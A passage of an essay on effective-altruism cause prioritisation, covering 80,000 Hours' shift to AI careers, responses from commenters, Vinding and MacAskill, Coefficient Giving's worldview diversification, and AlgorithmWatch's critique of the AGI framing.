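Fenwick defended the decision by saying that work to relieve present suffering remained incredibly valuable, but that the organisation thought its own "next marginal efforts" were best spent on AI. 80,000 Hours also said that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI, so it did not claim that importance alone determines what someone should work on.

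But 80,000 Hours was a large part of the field it was leaving. One more AI researcher hardly changes the value of the next one, whereas losing the best-known adviser changes the market for general careers advice a good deal. Jakob Lohmar argued in the discussion that effective altruism needs at least one organisation that advises on all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that the same reasoning applies to AI, since the movement also needs a strong adviser on AI careers and perhaps only 80,000 Hours could become one quickly.

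Jason concluded that the choice depends on which gap other people could fill sooner. Some replacements already existed, such as Probably Good, which gives advice across causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers, which covers work for animals. The Centre for Effective Altruism kept its policy of promoting the principles of effective altruism rather than any single cause, but said it lacked the staff to give careers advice. General advice was therefore probably easier to replace than the large audience that came with it.

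### What else the premise allows

People can also mean opposite things by "work on AI". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller told 80,000 Hours that the organization had done harm by encouraging people to join AI companies, which used them to look responsible while racing ahead. He wanted it to campaign for a complete stop. Koehler replied that the new focus included research on how a long pause could work, but that she was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI and more pessimistic about getting the whole world to stop. Both think AI is extremely important, but they would give the same graduate different career advice.

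Some altruists move quickly from "the future will be dominated by AI" to technical research on sudden, fast progress. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding argues that many other choices fit the same premise. The dominant "AI" could be software, copies of human brains, or people who have gradually upgraded themselves. "Dominated" could mean anything from the limited power of an elected government to power constrained only by physics. Arrangements might also differ from place to place, especially if civilisation spreads through space.

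Vinding thinks a slow transition, over decades or even centuries, is more likely than a sudden one. A slow transition could also end in lock-in, and people might have a better chance of influencing it without accidentally doing harm. If so, altruists may do more good by planning for slow progress, even if fast progress would be more dramatic. AI systems now do a large share of AI research, which counts against his doubts about speed. Another reason to attend to fast scenarios first is that only people working now can affect them, whereas later generations can help with a slow transition. But this doesn't apply to work that takes decades to produce results, such as building an institution or a movement.

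Vinding also questions whether altruists should try to influence the one system that will end up in charge, because they would have to identify it beforehand. Suppose ten companies are equally likely to build it. A project that affects only one company has a 10 per cent chance of affecting the right system. A law that binds all ten could be a fifth as effective at each company and still do twice as much good in expectation. He therefore favours work on values, institutions and relations between countries, as well as saving money and building a movement that can respond later. He does not say that technical research or AI policy is a waste of time. He is criticising an unspoken habit of thought, and he doubts that anyone who works on AI risk would explicitly reject his main points.

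In *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill also argues for a wider agenda, but one that keeps AGI at the centre. He proposes that effective altruists work on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including neglected subjects such as the character of AI systems, the welfare of digital minds, concentration of power and the settlement of space. They would continue to work on older causes such as global health and factory farming. One argument for this wider agenda is that a newcomer may add more to a subject with a handful of researchers than to alignment, which is more crowded now that AI companies fund it themselves.

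### Separate budgets for different moral outlooks

The funder Coefficient Giving spreads its money across several moral outlooks, a policy known as worldview diversification. One outlook gives most weight to people alive now, another to animals, and another to the far future. Each gets a budget, and staff look for the best grants by that outlook's standards.

Splitting a budget between moral views in proportion to confidence in each differs from adding up expected value. Suppose a funder is 90 per cent confident that people should care mainly about those alive now, and 10 per cent confident in longtermism. On the first view, a dollar does 10 units of good if spent on health and 5 if spent on AI. On the second, it does 1 unit if spent on health and 1,000 if spent on AI. Adding up expected value gives 9.1 units for health and 104.5 for AI, so AI gets the whole budget, even though the funder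 is 90 per cent confident in a view that favours health. If the budget is split, health gets 90 per cent of the money.

Adding up value across two moral theories assumes that a unit of good is the same thing in both, and it is unclear what would make that true. Giving each outlook a separate budget avoids the comparison and prevents a theory that assigns enormous values from determining all the funder's spending. But someone still has to choose the outlooks and their shares, and if longtermism is right, the funder in the example has spent most of its money badly.

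Zach Groff, who works on AI, made a related argument against 80,000 Hours' decision. He thought that putting existential risk first seems to require longtermism, and perhaps a willingness to stake everything on tiny probabilities, so a central organisation should leave room for causes that require neither. Koehler replied that the risks from AGI are high enough to justify prioritising them without relying on tiny probabilities, though one may need to care somewhat about future people.

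Coefficient Giving has not let AI crowd out its other causes. It has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, about three times the $336 million it had given to AI safety research by 2023, according to a count cited in Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. The two sums cover different periods, and it has made many AI grants since 2023, so the ratio doesn't show how it divides its money today. A funder of this size also has more reason to diversify than 80,000 Hours does, because it can fund all the best opportunities in a small field by itself.

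### Critics of the focus on AGI

Müller and Spielkamp wrote their paper in September 2025 for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They take long-term risks from AI seriously but reject AGI as the organising idea. They object, first, that people who talk about AGI treat its arrival as a fact that politics must adapt to, when societies could choose whether to build it. This criticism fits some company executives well but is less fair to 80,000 Hours, which includes research on a pause in its focus and whose forecast that AGI is likely does not imply that nobody can prevent it. Even so, an organisation that aims to help people through "the transition" may give less thought to how to avoid it.

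Müller and Spielkamp also object to false precision. Probabilities of AGI come from asking experts, not from counting repeated events, and multiplying even a 1 per cent chance by countless future people makes every present concern look trivial. They suggest that longtermists overlook dangers with longer chains of causes. For instance, human rights violations might weaken democracies, weaker democracies might fail to cooperate, and the world might then be unable to deal with an existential threat. They usefully warn against trusting a number because it is easy to calculate. But several steps in their own example are uncertain too, and anyone deciding whether this danger deserves more money than alignment has to judge how likely each step is.

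Their deepest objection is that some rights, such as those that protect dignity and autonomy, must not be traded against benefits elsewhere, however large. Someone who agrees can accept every forecast about AI and still reject the conclusion about priorities, because premise 6 would no longer justify overriding duties to people alive now for the sake of the far future. 80,000 Hours says it respects common-sense moral limits and does not take expected-value calculations literally, which narrows the disagreement but does not remove it.

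AlgorithmWatch instead tries to hold the makers and users of present AI systems to account. It develops methods for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights, and has studied whether chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation protect regional candidates in Germany. It also investigates data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. Müller and Spielkamp think that genuine dialogue with longtermists is impossible as long as they rank extinction above everything else. Yet both groups want governments to be able to inspect AI companies and limit their power. Such inspections could protect a worker from an unfair algorithm this year and might later uncover a plan to seize power.
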